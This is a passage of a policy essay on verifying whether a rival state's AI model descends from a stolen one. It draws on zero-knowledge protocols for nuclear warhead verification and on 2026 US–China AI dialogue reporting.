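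In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston had earlier proposed a way to avoid recording the secret measurement. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves bubbles in detectors behind it. The number of bubbles at each position depends on the material the beam passes through. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with enough bubbles to bring the total to an agreed number if the object is genuine.

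In this example, the agreed total is 1,000 and there are two detectors.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubbles the host loads in secret | 700 | 300 |
| Bubbles a genuine warhead adds | 300 | 700 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bubbles a fake adds | 500 | 500 |
| Total for the fake | 1,200 | 800 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees 1,000 twice, which reveals nothing about its design. The host could try to pass off the fake by loading 500 bubbles into each detector. To prevent this, the host must prepare two identical sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly decides which set goes behind the template and which behind the declared object. If the host prepares one set for the fake, there is a one in two chance that the inspector puts it behind the template, and the totals are then 800 and 1,200. After ten rounds, a cheat has less than a one in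 1,000 chance of passing.

Random variation in the neutron counts could also reveal the design. If the host loaded exactly 700 bubbles, only the 300 from the beam would vary, typically by about √300, or 17. An inspector who saw that spread over many runs could work out how many neutrons had come through the warhead. The host therefore loads the detectors by a random process of the same kind, so that every total varies by about √1,000, or 32, whatever the warhead's design. This protects only a host who presents a genuine warhead, because the totals for a fake reveal where it differs from a genuine one.

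Experiments with stand-ins for warheads have supported the idea. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used neutrons and bubble detectors to compare arrangements of metal cubes. In 2018, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian at MIT published a test of a different method, which uses high-energy photons to make each isotope emit its own pattern of radiation and hides the readings with a foil whose composition only the host knows. The method could tell proxy warheads from hoaxes.

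### What carries over to AI models

Verifying warheads and testing model descent both involve comparing secret objects with instruments that neither side trusts. Both also require input binding, which means confirming that the objects compared are the real ones, because a template is useless if it was a fake from the start. One proposal is for the inspector to take the template warhead from a randomly chosen missile already in service, since a host is unlikely to deploy fakes on all of them. An examiner who takes weights from randomly chosen machines in B's data centre relies on the same reasoning.

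AI models are easier to compare than warheads in one respect, because weights are numbers. B can send A a proof that A checks on its own machines, without trusting B's. Comparing warheads takes a physical measurement, so somebody has to trust a detector.

Weights are much easier to copy and replace than warheads. A state that dismantles a real warhead has one fewer, and needs scarce material and a guarded factory to build another. But it still has its real model after submitting it for a test, and can delete the file from one data centre while keeping a copy in another, without moving anything a satellite could see.

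The incentives are also the reverse of those in warhead verification. A state declaring a warhead wants a match, so to cheat it has to build a fake that behaves like the real thing, whereas a state accused of stealing a model wants a mismatch and can get one by submitting any unrelated file. The warhead protocol would be a much closer guide for a treaty that required B to show it was running a model inspectors had approved.

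### A procedure for two states

The two states could agree on the following procedure before they have a dispute. Each step gives at least one of them a reason to defect.

1. **Register commitments.** Each state publishes exactly 50 dated commitments a month and fills the places it doesn't need with random files, so the number reveals nothing about how many models it has. B gains by leaving out a stolen model. A gains by filling its spare places with fine-tunes of B's public models, which might match something B builds later.
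2. **Publish the program.** Both states fix the score and the threshold, and let outsiders try to defeat the program using open models. If B's researchers know a disguise that the score misses, B gains by keeping quiet about it, as intelligence agencies do with software flaws. A gains by arguing for a low threshold, which would produce more findings in its favour.
3. **Choose the machines.** For a simple score, each state uses its own computers and exchanges only masked numbers. The robust test needs a machine that holds both models, and whoever secretly controls that machine can read the other side's weights or change the result.
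4. **Check the files.** Inspectors compare each file with the registered commitment and with the machines that use the model. B gains most from defecting here, by hiding a data centre or presenting a decoy. A gains by sending inspectors who are really looking for military secrets.
5. **Run the test once.** Each state may use one committed file, even in the few repeats that the agreement allows after an error. A gains by asking to switch files, and B gains by causing errors that stop the run.
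6. **Release a yes or a no.** Both send their final shares to officials of a third state. Either state gains by withholding its share if it expects to lose, and A also gains by claiming afterwards that B cheated.
7. **Apply the rule for refusal.** A state that refuses, or fails to send its share, accepts a penalty that both agreed on in advance. B gains by refusing if the penalty is smaller than the harm it expects from the test. A gains by making false accusations, because an innocent B must then risk its model or pay.

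The fourth step is hardest for a secret model, because inspectors have no public answers to check the file against.

If the states need a shared machine, they could buy 20 identical ones from ordinary shops. One side takes apart ten chosen at random, and the other side does the same with ten from a second batch. They then pick one of the remaining machines at random. If B tampered with one machine in a batch of 20, it would have a 50% chance of escaping inspection and then a 10% chance of being chosen from the remaining ten, so B would have at most a 5% chance of success. Tampering with more machines lowers that chance, because inspectors are more likely to find one.

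This assumes that inspectors can recognise tampering. They could probably do so with a 6502 processor, but a modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors. Choosing chips at random also doesn't help if the manufacturer put the same backdoor into every chip. A score that the two states can compute jointly, each on its own machines, would be safer. If B already runs its model on American chips, such a test wouldn't add new reliance on them. The states would have to generate the protocol's random numbers themselves, because neither would accept a dealer chosen by the other.

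Whether the rule for refusal works depends on how well inspectors detect decoys. Suppose B would lose 100 units if its model leaked, and the test has a 1% chance of leaking it. An innocent B then expects to lose 1 unit by taking the test. A guilty B submits a worthless decoy, so it loses nothing from a leak, but it loses 50 units if inspectors detect the decoy.

| Chance that inspectors catch a decoy | Expected loss for an innocent B | Expected loss for a guilty B | Effect of the penalty for refusal |
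|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 5 | Between 1 and 5, only a guilty B refuses |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | Between 0.5 and 1, only an innocent B refuses |

When inspections are weak, a modest penalty for refusing the test falls on the innocent state. A penalty above 1 makes both states take the test, but the guilty state then gets a clean result 99% of the time. Harsher penalties therefore can't make up for poor input binding, meaning weak assurance that the weights tested are those of the models in dispute.

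International practice also gives reason to doubt that A would use such a right. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a site it suspects, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no member has ever done so. Inspectors do routinely visit facilities that members have declared. Regular tests of registered models may likewise be easier to sustain than tests that begin with an accusation.

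### Has the US–China dialogue touched verification?

According to the public accounts, rival states could not settle a dispute this way. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure includes a way to enforce or verify anything. It classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

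The plans for November didn't change this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks when he met Trump on 19 November. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement, so there is no shared text to verify.

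The governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The round was meant partly to work out the details of the incident channel, which could in principle carry an accusation of theft. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the agreed definition of an "incident" would include a stolen model. Even if it does, the channel would let A report its suspicion without giving B any way to disprove it.

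### Build the tools first, or expect refusal?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a verification method has to exist before negotiations begin, because otherwise states can only exchange promises. As a warning, they cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a system for verifying compliance. They contrast it with the nuclear non-proliferation regime, where inspectors account for nuclear material, visit sites and take environmental samples. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise expect verification to make countries more confident that others are keeping shared safety commitments, and to widen the scope for cooperation between the United States and China.

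The history of inspections supports only part of this argument. Nuclear inspectors strengthened their methods over time, and environmental sampling came with an additional agreement in 1997, long after the original treaty. Negotiators may therefore need a credible first method, but not a finished system.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejects the comparison with nuclear arms control. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China in an interview quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was talking about a slowdown in AI development, not a test of one model's ancestry, which is a much narrower thing to verify. But his objection applies even more strongly to a secret military model, because B would have to expose its best system to some risk to answer an accusation from the rival it built the system to compete with.

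Other experts doubt that the political conditions exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to give anything away.

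Sacks is right about what governments can verify today, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite this as the reason to start work now. The two governments could begin with open models, which would not require either to risk a secret. Each could disguise some fine-tuned versions and ask the other's researchers to identify them with a shared program. This would show both sides how often the program makes mistakes, but not whether either government would submit a model it wanted to hide.
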